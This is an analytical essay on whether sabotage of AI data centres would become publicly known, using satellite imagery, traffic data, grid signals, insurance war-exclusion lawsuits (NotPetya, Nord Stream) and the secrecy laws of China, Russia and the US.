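Commercial satellites differ in how often they pass and how much detail they record. Planet Labs, an American company with about 200 satellites, can photograph much of the Earth every day. Its images have pixels about three metres across, enough to show smoke or a scorched roof but not a hole a metre wide. Vantor's ten satellites can pick out something the size of a cutting board, according to Scientific American's *War is getting harder to hide from space*. They can return to an important place 15 times a day and deliver pictures in as little as 15 minutes, but they can't watch the whole planet that closely. Igor Morić of Princeton University calculates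 that all commercial satellites together could photograph every spot on Earth every few hours.

The public sees satellite evidence of an attack only if someone takes an image of the site, buys it and publishes it. Within two days of the strike on Sasovo, a channel called "Absolutely Reliable Source" carried Planet images showing a damaged roof and traces of fire. Airbus took more detailed images on 12 October, four days after the strike, and the press published them on about 15 October. Analysts compared them with images from the previous October and found that about a third of the building was damaged and that the blackened roof appeared to have holes through it.

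Clouds can add to the delay. If they spoil 70 per cent of passes and each pass is independent, a satellite that passes once a day has a 30 per cent chance of getting a clear picture on the first day and a 76 per cent chance of getting at least one by the fourth. The real chance by the fourth day is lower because cloudy days tend to follow one another. Radar satellites can take images through cloud, but those images take more skill to read.

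Images of a damaged roof are a poor guide to the damage inside. OBOZ.UA estimates that Sasovo held about 1,500 racks of servers, so if they were spread evenly, about 500 stood beneath the damaged third of the roof. The actual loss could be much smaller if the fire stayed in the roof, or much larger if water and soot spread. Amazon reported water damage at its Gulf sites, and Mikhail Klimarev, who heads the Internet Protection Society, a Russian activist group, warned that soot harms electronics. He thought it unlikely that anything at the Yandex sites had survived intact, but he based this on the fire, not on an inspection.

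Satellites are better at showing that something happened than at showing who did it. Scientific American notes that AI can alter real images or invent false ones, so a picture on an anonymous channel needs confirmation. In the Sasovo case, two unrelated companies photographed similar damage, which makes a forgery very unlikely.

UA.News reports that Yandex's mapping service had covered a Russian missile battery near Kronstadt with an image of a forest. However, Yandex could not alter the images of its own roof that Planet and Airbus sold.

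### Who can hold the pictures back

Satellite companies can refuse to sell images or delay their release. The day after the war with Iran began, Planet sent journalists pictures of damage at Iranian bases. It later announced a 14-day delay on images of some areas of the Middle East. If the delay had covered Amazon's sites on 1 March and nobody else had published anything, the public would have waited until the middle of the month to see the damage. But Amazon identified drones as the cause after a day and a half, so the delay could have hidden only the extent of the damage.

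Planet isn't the only supplier of satellite images, and Scientific American points out that its delay in releasing them did not leave everyone without a view. Still, it can matter who decides when images are released. The New York Times used satellite images to confirm that an American strike had hit an Iranian elementary school by mistake. Without the images, readers would have had to choose between the accounts of governments with an interest in the answer.

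The US government can do more than persuade American satellite operators, because their licences allow it to restrict what they collect or sell when national security requires it. In 2001 it instead bought exclusive rights to the best commercial images of Afghanistan. It could try either method to hide damage at an American AI campus, but it would have less influence over Airbus, a European company, and hardly any over Chinese operators. As with suppliers and investors, a single operator it couldn't silence would be enough to reveal the damage.

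### What internet traffic can show

Cloudflare relays traffic between many websites and their visitors, and it records a connection failure when it can't reach a website's original server. Cloudflare's *Shutdowns, power outages, and conflict* (2026) reports that these failures rose for Amazon's UAE and Bahrain regions on 1 and 2 March and stayed high for several days. This is evidence that the servers were out of reach, and Amazon could not control its content or timing.

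A fall in internet traffic does not show what caused it. When Russia attacked the power supply of Ukraine's Kharkiv region on 26 January, internet traffic from the region fell by about 50 per cent. On 25 March, traffic from TalkTalk, a British broadband provider, fell by nearly 50 per cent, and TalkTalk never publicly disclosed why. Cloudflare could explain the drop in Kharkiv because the attack was already public. Its review of the first quarter also covers large drops caused by a storm in Portugal, the collapse of Cuba's electricity grid and a damaged undersea cable.

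Traffic data also fails to reveal strikes where a government has already cut the connection. Iran shut down its internet on 28 February, and traffic fell to well under 1 per cent of its previous level. Cloudflare found the country still largely offline in late April. Egypt Independent reports that the United States attacked an Iranian data centre during the conflict. If a strike of that kind took place during the shutdown, it could have caused almost no further drop in traffic.

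Outsiders can also misread a drop in traffic. After the strikes on Yandex, Collins (2026) reported in *Russian bot traffic decimated overnight after Ukraine drone strikes* that automated traffic from Russia had collapsed. Tom's Hardware's *Malicious Russian disinformation bot traffic barely flinches* then used Cloudflare's data to report that 170 million automated attacks had moved from Yandex's addresses to other hosts.

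User complaints are also a weak measure of damage, because they depend on how well the company can shift work to other buildings. In the first hours at Sasovo, public outage monitors showed no widespread failure of Yandex's main consumer services. Over 24 hours, the monitoring site Detector404 registered 58,268 complaints. Yandex had rehearsed losing one data centre, but it lost three in four days. Mike Chapple of the University of Notre Dame explained in *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) that Amazon generally sets up its services so that losing one data centre makes little difference. An attacker who disabled a single hall of a well-designed cloud might therefore cause no outage that customers could see.

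Traffic data is even less informative about frontier training, because traffic between the chips stays inside the building and outsiders can measure only what crosses the public internet. If the same campus also ran a chatbot for customers, users would notice slower service, but the developer could move that work elsewhere and blame the slowdown on high demand.

### What status pages and customers can show

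A provider writes its own status page, so the page is most reliable on when a failure happened and least reliable on why. Amazon had strong reasons to report the outage promptly because customers needed to move their work, but they could do that without knowing about the drones. Outside services keep copies of status updates, so a provider can't erase its first explanation by editing the page. IsDown and Pingoru preserved Amazon's reference to a "localized power issue" after the company had attributed the outage to drone strikes.

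The copies can also mislead about when an incident ended. Pingoru lists the incident that began on 1 March as resolved on 21 April, but in September Amazon still could not restore access to the zone that the objects had hit. Pingoru may have marked it resolved only because Amazon had taken its notice down or moved it.

On 4 March, Amazon told affected customers that it would update them through private dashboards from then on, according to Red Hat's *AWS Outage* (2026). But Red Hat, a software company, published that message on its status page because its own customers needed an explanation. Alkira and MongoDB also had customers who needed an explanation, and Amazon could not easily ask all these companies to stop sharing information.

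This illustrates the argument about many independent parties, but customers provided independent evidence only of the outage and mostly repeated what Amazon told them about its cause. Alkira's record of the second failure in Bahrain gave the time to the second and otherwise referred readers to Amazon's dashboard. If Amazon had mistakenly believed the fire was an accident, its customers' pages would have repeated the error.

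A tenant of a frontier campus may have only one landlord and no reason to publish anything about the campus. Anthropic reports product outages on a status page, but the loss of a training cluster would not be a product outage. Its customers would learn of the loss indirectly, through stricter usage limits or a late release, both of which can have ordinary explanations.

### What the electricity grid can show

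When a large data centre stops drawing power, the grid operator sees it almost at once. Supply and demand must match from moment to moment, so a sudden loss of demand raises the frequency of the alternating current, which is normally 60 hertz in North America.

The best-documented case happened in northern Virginia on 10 July 2024. A protective device failed on a high-voltage line, and automatic switches repeatedly tried to restore the line, causing six faults in 82 seconds. Each fault made the voltage dip, and backup systems at dozens of data centres responded by switching to their own power. This removed about 1,500 megawatts of demand from the grid, and the frequency rose to about 60.05 hertz. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, described these events in a review published in January 2025.

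That was more power than the whole New Carlisle campus has for its computing hardware, and no attack caused the loss. NERC's engineers could explain the loss because utilities gave them detailed recordings. The data centres were undamaged, and staff reconnected them by hand over the following hours.

The grid operators knew about the loss within seconds, but NERC took about six months to publish its review, which did not name the data centre companies. Researchers can detect such a loss much sooner. A group at the University of Tennessee measures grid frequency with sensors plugged into ordinary wall sockets and can estimate roughly where a disturbance began. Scaling from the Virginia figures, the loss of New Carlisle would raise the frequency by about 0.03 hertz, not far above the grid's normal fluctuations. Probably only the utility would notice the loss of one hall, or of all 12 megawatts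 at Sasovo.

Power use at an AI campus also drops for harmless reasons. Chips draw much less electricity when they are idle, and ordinary faults interrupt a large training run several times a day. The utility would need to know how demand varies on a normal day before it could recognize a suspicious drop. It also sees less of the demand at a campus that generates part of its own electricity, as Colossus 2 does with gas turbines.

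A long outage would be easier to recognise. If a campus that normally draws a gigawatt drew almost nothing for a week, the utility's control room staff would know, and so would the companies that sell power into the same market. But a saboteur who corrupted the calculations and left the chips running would hardly change the load.

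## How insurance disputes force the question of who attacked

Customers, satellite companies and utilities may notice that a data centre has stopped working, but they have little to gain from proving who stopped it. An insurer could save hundreds of millions of dollars by proving that a foreign government was responsible, because many policies don't cover damage caused by foreign governments.

Owners of large sites usually buy all-risks property insurance, which covers any physical loss that the policy doesn't exclude. After a fire, the owner only has to show that the damage happened. An insurer that relies on a war exclusion, a clause that excludes losses caused by war or hostile states, has to prove that the clause applies. It therefore hires investigators, and if it refuses to pay and the owner sues, a court has to weigh evidence about the cause and perhaps the culprit, questions that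 the governments on both sides may have wanted to leave open.

Judges have so far avoided ruling on who was responsible for an attack, including in the best-known suits, which concern the 2017 NotPetya malware and the 2022 sabotage of the Nord Stream gas pipelines.

### Merck, Mondelez and NotPetya

In June 2017 hackers used M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program, to spread malicious software called NotPetya. It looked like ransomware but destroyed data, and it spread far beyond Ukraine. In February 2018 the United States and Britain publicly blamed the Russian military.

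NotPetya infected 10,000 computers at the American drug company Merck within 90 seconds and more than 40,000 in all, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Merck Cyberattack Damages Don't Fall Within Policy Exclusion for Hostile/Warlike Action* (2023). National Law Review puts Merck's losses at more than $1.4 billion and its property cover at $1.75 billion. Merck reported its loss to 26 insurers, and most replied that an exclusion might apply, according to Claims Journal's *N.J. Appeals Court Rules War Exclusion Doesn’t Apply to NotPetya Attack* (2023). The exclusion covered "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by governments, armed forces or their agents. Simpson Thacher's *New Jersey Appellate Court Affirms That War Exclusion Does Not Bar Coverage* (2023) reports that the insurers cited a consultant who thought people working for Russia had very likely organised the attack.

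That finding did not matter on appeal. In *Merck & Co. v. Ace Am. Ins. Co.* (Currier, 2023), the New Jersey appeals court upheld Merck's claim on 1 May 2023. It held that the exclusion did not apply to a cyberattack on a non-military company, whether a private group or a government was behind it. Merck had already settled with many of the insurers, and it settled with the rest in January 2024, before the state's Supreme Court could hear their appeal.

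The food company Mondelez lost more than 1,700 servers and 24,000 laptops to NotPetya and claimed $100 million from Zurich American, according to The Record's *Mondelez and Zurich reach settlement in NotPetya cyberattack insurance suit*. The exclusion in Mondelez's policy, reproduced in Masters (2022), is almost the same as Merck's. Mondelez sued in October 2018, and a jury trial began four years later. The two sides settled on 27 October 2022, the day the trial was due to close, according to Wood's *Mondelez, Zurich Settle NotPetya Dispute Before Trial Close* (2022). They didn't disclose the terms. Reinsurance News' *Zurich settles NotPetya cyber lawsuit* reports that many in the industry had hoped for a precedent.

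The insurers in both cases could cite governments that had already accused Russia. If no government had said who was responsible, the insurers would have had to build the case against a state themselves.

### How Lloyd's clauses decide that a state was behind an attack

Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where insurers share large risks, has tried to make such clauses clearer. In August 2022 it announced that standalone cyber policies must exclude losses from state-backed cyberattacks unless Lloyd's agreed otherwise. Clifford Chance's *Lloyd's cyber war exclusion* (2023) explains that the rule took effect on 31 March 2023 and that policies sold elsewhere may differ. At a minimum, the clause must exclude losses from war and from state-backed attacks that significantly impair a country's ability to function or defend itself. It must also set out a robust way to decide which state was behind an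 attack.

The Lloyd's Market Association, a trade body, drafted model clauses in November 2021. Their main test was whether the government of the country where the affected computers were located attributed the attack to another state. Until it did, the insurer could rely on a reasonable inference about who was responsible and pay nothing. If the government took too long or declined, the insurer had to prove with other evidence that a state was responsible. The association softened this in January 2023. In one set of revised clauses, both sides consider whatever reasonable evidence they have, which may include an official attribution. A second set doesn't say how to attribute an attack.

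Under the 2021 wording, if hackers had disabled a data hall in Indiana and the US government had refused to say who did it, the owner could have waited months for its insurance payment. The owner would then have had reason to press officials for an answer, but also to hope that they didn't blame a state.

The type of exclusion clause determines whether the attacker's identity matters. Lloyd's *State backed cyber attack wordings* (2024) sorts the clauses into seven types. Type 1 excludes every state-backed cyberattack, in war or peace, so a dispute over a single hacked data centre would depend on whether a state backed the attack. Types 2 and 3 exclude peacetime attacks only if they significantly impair a state. A hack that ruined one company's chips would probably not meet that threshold, so the insurer would have to pay even if a foreign intelligence service admitted to the attack.

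Type 5 clauses define impairment partly by whether a state responds with force and partly by whether the attack broadly affects infrastructure. A government that retaliated militarily for a wide-ranging cyberattack could therefore help insurers avoid paying its own companies' claims. Lloyd's has barred types 4 and 7 from new policies and is letting the exemptions for type 6 expire.

Some observers expected the 2022 rule to cause more disputes because it is so hard to establish that a state was behind a cyberattack, according to Today's General Counsel's *Lloyd's Bulletin Y5381 Has The Market In A Tizzy* (2022).

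### Four suspects and one war

On 26 September 2022 explosions ruptured both Nord Stream 1 pipelines, which carried Russian gas to Germany under the Baltic Sea. Russia, Ukraine and the United States have all denied responsibility. The pipelines' owner, Nord Stream AG, sued its insurers in London for about €580 million. The company is Swiss, but a subsidiary of Gazprom, Russia's state-controlled gas producer, holds 51 per cent of it.

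The Nord Stream policy excluded damage "directly or indirectly occasioned by, happening through, or in consequence of war", as well as destruction by, or on the orders of, any government. When the trial opened in April 2026, the insurers' lawyer, Simon Salzedo, said they didn't need to prove who had carried out the attack. They had to show only that a state was more likely than not involved, or that the war in Ukraine had influenced the attack, according to Tobin in *Nord Stream blasts due to war, say insurers seeking to avoid pay out*.

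In *Nord Stream AG v Lloyd's Insurance Company S.A*, the High Court dismissed the claim on 6 July 2026 (Moulder, 2026). The judge noted that the two sides agreed there were only four possible culprits: the Ukrainian state, a group of Ukrainians acting without it, Russia and the United States. For each, she asked whether the war would have been a significant cause of its decision to attack. Ukraine would have wanted to retaliate and to cut the gas revenue that helped to pay for the invasion, and a Ukrainian group would have had the same motives. Russia had no reason to destroy the pipelines before the invasion, but afterwards it might have wanted to punish Germany for supporting Ukraine. The United States would have been threatening Russia over the war, and it no longer had to fear provoking an invasion. The answer was yes each time, so she made no finding on who did it.

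The American case was the weakest. The journalist Seymour Hersh has reported that Washington decided on the attack in November 2021, three months before the invasion. Moulder relied on the insurers' expert, who said the invasion would still have made the sabotage conceivable. She also required a significant cause only to be noticeable, not to outweigh the others.

This reasoning works only when every suspect would have acted because of the same war. If the war is 90 per cent likely to have been a significant cause whichever suspect is guilty, the exclusion is 90 per cent likely to apply. In peacetime the reasoning would usually fail. Suppose a data hall burns down, and investigators put the odds at 40 per cent for a foreign state, 30 per cent for criminals and 30 per cent for a faulty battery. If the policy excludes only attacks by foreign states, the insurer can't meet the civil standard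 of more likely than not unless it finds better evidence of what caused the fire.

Wikborg Rein (2026), a Norwegian law firm, calls the court's approach in the Nord Stream ruling novel, while HFW's *Court dismisses Nord Stream pipeline insurance claim* finds the result unsurprising because the exclusion was so wide. Mondaq's *High Court Rules Against Nord Stream AG In Pipeline Explosions Insurance Claim* adds that experts for both sides agreed that insurers generally didn't sell war cover for fixed offshore structures. The decision doesn't bind other High Court judges, but many commercial policies contain similar words, and Mondaq's *Nord Stream Ruling Broadens The Reach Of War Exclusions* predicts that insurers will rely on it in disputes over losses in the Middle East as well as Europe. Amazon blamed "the ongoing conflict" for the drone damage to its Gulf data centres, which would probably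 be enough to trigger a clause like Nord Stream's.

### What the trial made public

Governments held much of the best evidence about Nord Stream and released little of it. Sweden and Denmark closed the blast sites, so the owner couldn't start inspecting them until 29 October and 12 November 2022, and neither country has made its findings available. German prosecutors gave the owner part of their file, which the insurers then saw, but the court kept the documents off the public record and only people who had promised confidentiality could read them. In the United States, the government can go further and invoke the state secrets privilege to keep evidence out of a private lawsuit.

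The trial still put a lot on the record. The judgment describes the explosives, summarises press reports that Ukrainian officers directed the attack from a rented yacht, and cites a German court's December 2025 finding that one suspect had very probably acted for a foreign state. Newspapers had already reported much of this, but the suit gave both sides a reason to have experts test it under oath.

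Russia's government has accused Ukraine of the attack, but blaming Ukraine in court would have helped the insurers. The pipeline company, which Russia's largest gas company controls, instead told the court that no expert could say which government, if any, was responsible. Its lawyers also pointed out that Ukraine had repeatedly denied involvement.

### What an owner gains by naming a state

The owner of a damaged data centre would face a similar choice. Blaming a foreign intelligence service makes weak security look more forgivable, since few companies could have kept such an attacker out, but the company may lose its insurance cover. Calling the damage an accident protects the cover, but a company that knows it was attacked would be lying to its insurers and possibly to its investors.

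Suppose hackers destroy equipment that a company has insured for $1 billion, under a clause that excludes all state-backed cyberattacks. The figures here are invented. If the company publicly blames a state, it saves $200 million in lawsuits and lost customers, but the insurers have a 70 per cent chance of proving that a state did it. If it says only that an unidentified intruder got in, their chance falls to 20 per cent. If it falsely reports an accident, their chance is 5 per cent, but there is a 20 per cent chance that the lie is discovered, which would cost the company the whole payout and another $600 million in penalties and lawsuits.

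| What the company says | Expected payout | Other expected gains or losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state did it | $300 million | +$200 million | $500 million |
| An unidentified intruder did it | $800 million | None | $800 million |
| It was an accident (false) | $760 million | −$120 million | $640 million |

The company does best by admitting the attack without naming the attacker, which the US disclosure rule for cyber incidents also allows. Lying about the attack would benefit the company only if the chance of exposure were below about 10 per cent, but its engineers would know the truth. Blaming a state would be best if the equipment were insured for less than $400 million.

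The insurers have the opposite interest. With $1 billion at stake, an investigation that raised their chance of proving state involvement by five percentage points would be worth up to $50 million to them, enough to fund extensive forensic work that no government had ordered. If the owner also held separate political violence insurance, which can cover war, the two groups of insurers would argue against each other about who attacked. Lenders might join the dispute too, because they usually require borrowers to insure the buildings that secure a loan.

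### Years in court, or no claim at all

These disputes are slow. Merck's appeal ruling came almost six years after NotPetya, Mondelez settled after more than five, and the Nord Stream judgment took three years and nine months. A government would decide whether to retaliate for an attack on a data centre long before a judge heard any evidence.

Most disputes also never reach a public ruling. Insurers and owners can settle privately, as Mondelez and its insurer did, and many large commercial policies send disputes to confidential arbitration. In either case, investigators may establish who attacked without the public finding out. Dozens of companies could still know, as Merck's 26 insurers did, but similar confidentiality terms would bind them all.

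Some owners are rich enough to absorb their own losses. They make no insurance claim, so no insurer investigates the attack and no court hears the evidence. Such an owner also has no insurance coverage to lose by accusing a foreign government, and in the example above it would gain $200 million by doing so.

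## Whether secrecy is easier for Chinese and government-run compute

Most of the evidence so far comes from countries whose governments can't order a company, its insurers and the press to keep quiet. The Chinese government has far more power to do that. The Russian government gave itself the right in August 2026 to take over companies that fail to protect their sites properly. The US government has neither power in peacetime, but it can move AI computers onto government land or run them itself.

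### Companies own much of China's AI compute too

Worldwide, companies' share of the computing power in AI supercomputers rose from less than 40 per cent in 2019 to about 80 per cent in 2025, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). The share of governments and universities fell to about 15 per cent.

Companies also own large sites in China. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes a campus in Inner Mongolia with about 221 megawatts for its computing hardware, roughly a fifth of New Carlisle's power. Its operator, VNET, trades on Nasdaq. Huawei owns the chips at a 170-megawatt site near Hohhot, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), and Alibaba owns those at a 169-megawatt site in Hebei province, according to Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* (2026). Together the three sites have just over half of New Carlisle's power. Alibaba's cloud business runs nearly half of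 the data centres in the city of Ulanqab, where Huawei, DeepSeek and Apple have also built, according to Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026).

State companies build AI sites as well. China Mobile, the state-controlled telephone operator, has a large one in Inner Mongolia, RCR Wireless (2025) reported.

Huawei and ByteDance have no publicly traded shares, but Alibaba is listed in New York and Hong Kong. The model developers Zhipu and MiniMax went public in Hong Kong (South China Morning Post, *MiniMax and Zhipu’s stellar Hong Kong IPOs supercharge China’s AI ambitions*). Both are now preparing mainland listings, according to China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch* (2026). Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, plans to list in Hong Kong in early 2027, according to Bloomberg's *Moonshot said to eye Hong Kong IPO in early 2027*.

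DeepSeek hopes to list in Shanghai as early as the second quarter of 2027. China Money Network's *The Rise of Moonshot AI and DeepSeek in China’s AI IPO Rush* (2026) reports that DeepSeek raised $7.4 billion in June on unusual terms. Commercial investors accepted no voting rights and promised not to sell for five years, while a state-backed AI fund got voting rights and no such restriction. If an attack destroyed DeepSeek's computers, those commercial investors could ask for an explanation but would have no votes to press for one.

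Some Chinese compute is outside China. Vogt and Kollars, writing for the Modern War Institute, note that Chinese firms have invested heavily in data centres in Johor, Malaysia, alongside American ones. Malaysian firefighters and reporters would see the evidence of an attack there.

### Reports to the state within hours

The *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*, translated by China Law Library, have since 1 November 2025 required anyone who runs a network in China to report serious incidents to the authorities. Operators of critical information infrastructure have one hour, bodies under the central government have two, and everyone else has four. For the most serious incidents, officials must then tell the national authorities within another 30 minutes or an hour. Beijing could therefore know about a wrecked data centre within 90 minutes if it counted as critical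 infrastructure, and within five hours if it didn't. The EU's NIS2 directive allows 24 hours for a first warning.

The duty to report starts at the second-lowest of four severity levels, which Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025) translates as "relatively major". The guidelines attached to the measures set several tests for that level, including a direct loss of 5 million yuan (about $700,000). The loss from a burnt data hall would easily exceed that.

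The definition of an incident covers cyberattacks, human error, faulty hardware and software, and force majeure. A company would have to report a missile strike or a battery fire as well as a hack, and it couldn't avoid reporting by calling sabotage an accident. The report must include any leads on potential attackers. If the company can't yet assess the cause, it can send the basic facts first and the rest within 24 hours. It must submit a full analysis within 30 days after the incident ends.

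According to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, operators face heavier punishment if late or false reporting, or concealment, leads to serious harm, and may escape punishment if they took reasonable precautions and reported on time. A manager who had neglected security might still prefer to blame the hardware rather than report an attack. The reporting deadline also runs only from when the operator becomes aware of an incident, and an operator may never notice that an attack spoiled a training run.

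The measures don't require companies or officials to tell the public, and incidents that involve state secrets go through separate channels. Within a day, Beijing would probably learn the first and last of the four facts an attacker may want to hide and have early clues about the other two, while the Chinese public might learn none of them.

### When a listed company must stay silent

The current version of China's state-secrets law took effect in May 2024. It defines a state secret as a matter that concerns national security and interests, that officials have designated by legal procedure, and that only a limited group may know for a limited time. NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets 2024 Revision Comparison Chart* (2024) reproduces the text. The definition doesn't depend on who owns the information, whereas American classification rules don't cover a company's own knowledge of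 its burnt chips.

China Securities Regulatory Commission rules in force since July 2025 apply the secrecy law to companies listed on the mainland. They exempt a company from disclosing state secrets and also forbid it to reveal them in filings, interviews, press releases or answers to investors. The company can use code names or summaries, or skip the announcement if those would still give the secret away. The American delay rule, by contrast, can't force a company to stay silent.

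The same rules let companies withhold trade secrets, but only until the information leaks or rumours reach the market. No such limit applies to state secrets. If a rumour spread in Shanghai that saboteurs had wrecked a listed company's data hall, the company would have to respond unless the matter were a state secret, in which case it would have to stay silent.

A company can't declare an attack secret just to avoid embarrassment. It must have solid evidence that the exemption applies, get its chairman to sign the record, and send the paperwork to regulators after each periodic report. The China Securities Regulatory Commission cited suspected abuse of the exemptions as one reason for the new rules. Officials would also have to designate the attack as secret, and most commercial data centres don't start out with secret status.

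Even unclassified reports may stay hidden. Article 64 of the secrets law requires government bodies to protect "work secrets", unclassified information whose release could do harm. Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* explains that this applies mainly to government staff, which would include the officials who receive incident reports. China Daily reported that internet companies must have procedures for dealing with leaks of state secrets on their services.

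Listing abroad weakens these controls without removing them. Hong Kong law requires companies to disclose price-sensitive information promptly, but the regulator can waive this duty if the law of another place, including the mainland, forbids disclosure. China also has secrecy rules for companies that list overseas, according to Xinhua's *China revises regulation on secret protection, archive management in overseas listing* (2023). VNET files reports in the United States, but under the lighter reporting rules for foreign companies.

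### Attacks that China chose to publicise

On 27 January 2025 DeepSeek announced on its status page that it was limiting new registrations because of "large-scale malicious attacks". Its chatbot had just become the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value that day as investors wondered whether DeepSeek's cheap models would reduce demand for chips. Within days a Chinese security company told state media that password-guessing attacks on DeepSeek had come from addresses in the United States. Attackers can route traffic through machines anywhere, so the addresses don't show who was responsible.

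DeepSeek had a commercial reason to speak publicly, because new users around the world couldn't sign up. But it couldn't control what others disclosed. On 29 January the security firm Wiz revealed that DeepSeek had left a database containing users' chats open to anyone on the internet.

In the second case, the Ministry of State Security accused the US National Security Agency on 19 October 2025 of hacking the National Time Service Center, the state institute in Xi'an that generates Beijing's standard time. According to the ministry, the agency began in March 2022 by stealing data from employees' phones, and between August 2023 and June 2024 it used 42 hacking tools against the centre's internal networks. Washington didn't confirm the accusation. The ministry published the accusation about sixteen months after the last activity it described, during a trade dispute with the United States.

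No shareholder or customer forced the ministry to act, so a government can choose when to disclose an attack on a site it runs. An attacker can therefore infer little from a year of silence about whether disclosure will come in the next. We cannot know how often Beijing stays silent from the cases it has publicised, and both cases discussed here allowed Chinese officials or state media to blame the United States.

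Chinese censors can't hide information that people outside the country already have. In June 2022 an anonymous seller on a hacking forum offered records of about a billion people, which the seller said came from the Shanghai police. Censors removed discussion of the leak from Chinese social media and the authorities didn't comment, but foreign reporters confirmed some of the records by calling people named in them.

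### Russia's power to take over a damaged site

On 24 August 2026 President Vladimir Putin signed Decree 604, which lets the government place a company under "temporary administration". Morgan Lewis' *Russia’s President Adopts New Decree on Forced Takeover of Businesses* (2026) lists weak defences against drones and slow repairs after an attack among the grounds. The decree covers communications facilities and anything else that officials consider important to security or the economy, so it could easily apply to data centres. By default the federal property agency takes over all of the owner's powers except the right to sell.

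First Deputy Prime Minister Denis Manturov has denied that the decree amounts to nationalisation, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, August 25, 2026* (2026). But The Insider pointed out that it sets no time limit on state control. The lawyer Sergei Uchitel warned that owners would end up selling on terms they hadn't really chosen, according to Euronews' *Putin signs decree allowing state seizure of businesses hit by drone strikes* (2026).

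An owner who admits serious damage, or says that repairs will take months, now gives the government a reason to take over. This may be partly why Yandex, Sberbank and VKontakte said so little after the October strikes, although wartime caution would explain it equally well. Once an administrator runs a company, the state also controls its press office.

Yet the October strikes became public within hours, because Yandex's customers lost service and open-source groups identified the fire. Moscow also can't control what the attacker discloses. In April 2024, hackers linked to Ukraine's security service claimed to have destroyed 300 terabytes of data at OwenCloud, a Russian data centre (Rough 2025, *Data Centers on the 21st Century Battlefield*).

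### American compute on government land

In July 2025 the US Department of Energy chose four of its sites for AI data centres, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee. That October the Air Force offered land on five bases. Private developers would pay for the buildings and run them. A base has its own fire brigade and keeps reporters out, so news of a fire would spread more slowly than in Almere. But a listed owner would still have disclosure duties to investors, and its lenders and insurers would still want to know what had burned.

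Secrecy is even stricter in classified clouds, such as the one Amazon has run for the US intelligence agencies since 2014. Its customers are government departments, its engineers have security clearances, and officials can classify what happens inside because the information belongs to the government. Staff who disclose classified information may go to prison. Grimes's lowest estimated leak rate came from the National Security Agency, where people work under similar rules. However, Amazon would still have to report a large loss in its published accounts.

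Some Americans want the government to take charge of the most advanced AI. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Rough suggests that military doctrine include procedures for nationalising critical computing resources in an emergency. Hendrycks and colleagues oppose a Manhattan Project for AI because they expect it to provoke sabotage by rivals.

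A government-run project would have no shareholders, commercial customers or insurers, but it would still need money from Congress, chips from Nvidia or its competitors, and enough electricity for a city. Public ownership also doesn't guarantee secrecy. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* notes that companies are less likely than public owners to publish data on their systems.

In 2016 North Korean hackers broke into the data centre that South Korea's defence ministry runs for the armed forces. They took about 235 gigabytes of classified files, according to Rough. The ministry admitted an intrusion that December, and in October 2017 a member of parliament revealed how much data was stolen. The legislature disclosed the scale of the theft, as shareholders or insurers might have at a private company, but it took about a year.

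| Arrangement | Who falls silent | Who can still speak |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese company listed on the mainland | If officials classify the attack: the owner, its domestic lenders and suppliers, and the Chinese press | Foreign customers and reporters, satellite companies, the attacker |
| Chinese company listed in Hong Kong or New York | Much the same, if the regulator grants a waiver | The same, plus foreign shareholders and analysts |
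| Russian company under state administration | The owner's managers | Customers, open-source groups, satellite companies, Ukraine |
| Private American site on federal land | Local firefighters and reporters, at least at first | The owner, tenant, lenders, insurers, electricity company and satellite companies |
| Classified American cloud | Staff with clearances, government customers | Congress, leakers, satellite companies, and the cloud company about a very large loss |
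| American government project | Shareholders, insurers and commercial customers, because it has none | Congress, suppliers, the electricity company, leakers, satellite companies |

### How unequal secrecy affects the choice of attack

If attacks on American sites usually become public and attacks on Chinese sites usually don't, the two governments have different reasons to choose quiet methods.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a quiet attack such as spoiling a training run sets a rival back by one month, while destroying a data hall sets it back by six. Public blame harms the attacker as much as losing eight months of progress, through sanctions and lost allies. If a quiet attack in either country has a 10 per cent chance of ending in public blame, it is worth 1 − 0.1 × 8 = 0.2 months to the attacker. If destroying a data hall in the United States has a 90 per cent chance of ending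 in public blame, it is worth 6 − 0.9 × 8 = −1.2 months to China. If the chance is only 40 per cent in China, the same attack there is worth 6 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8 months to the United States. China would then choose quiet sabotage, and the United States would choose destruction. With these figures, destruction is the better choice for the attacker whenever its chance of ending in public blame is below 72.5 per cent.

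The calculation's main weakness is that it treats publicity as the only drawback of an attack. Beijing would hear of a destroyed hall within hours, whether or not the public did, and could retaliate. If its retaliation did the United States harm worth three months after every destructive attack, the American gain of 2.8 months would become a loss of 0.2, and Washington would also do better with quiet sabotage. So the asymmetry leaves the United States freer to attack only if Beijing would retaliate for a public attack but not a secret one. Syria responded somewhat like this to Israel's strike in 2007, but it was far weaker than Israel.

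The United States' openness also makes its own attacks harder to keep secret. Officials told The New York Times about the American role in Stuxnet, and a reporter would have much more trouble finding such a source in Beijing. If an American president ordered an attack on a Chinese site, the American press could therefore report it before the Chinese government had decided what to say.

Chinese intelligence officers could look for signs that an attack had worked in American securities filings, court records and newspapers. American officers would find much less in the Chinese press and would have to rely on spies, intercepted messages and satellites. An attacker that can't tell whether a quiet attack worked may repeat it, which raises the chance of discovery, or switch to a method whose results are visible by satellite.

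### Satellites photograph both countries

Chinese secrecy would do little to hide visible damage from satellites. Epoch AI dated the construction of the Ulanqab campus largely from satellite images, which show workers clearing land in March 2024, five unfinished buildings in February 2025, and four buildings that Epoch AI considers operational by March 2026. A burnt roof there would be as visible as one in Indiana, and Chinese officials have no say over the images that Planet or Airbus sells. American researchers also used commercial satellite images to find the missile silos in western China.

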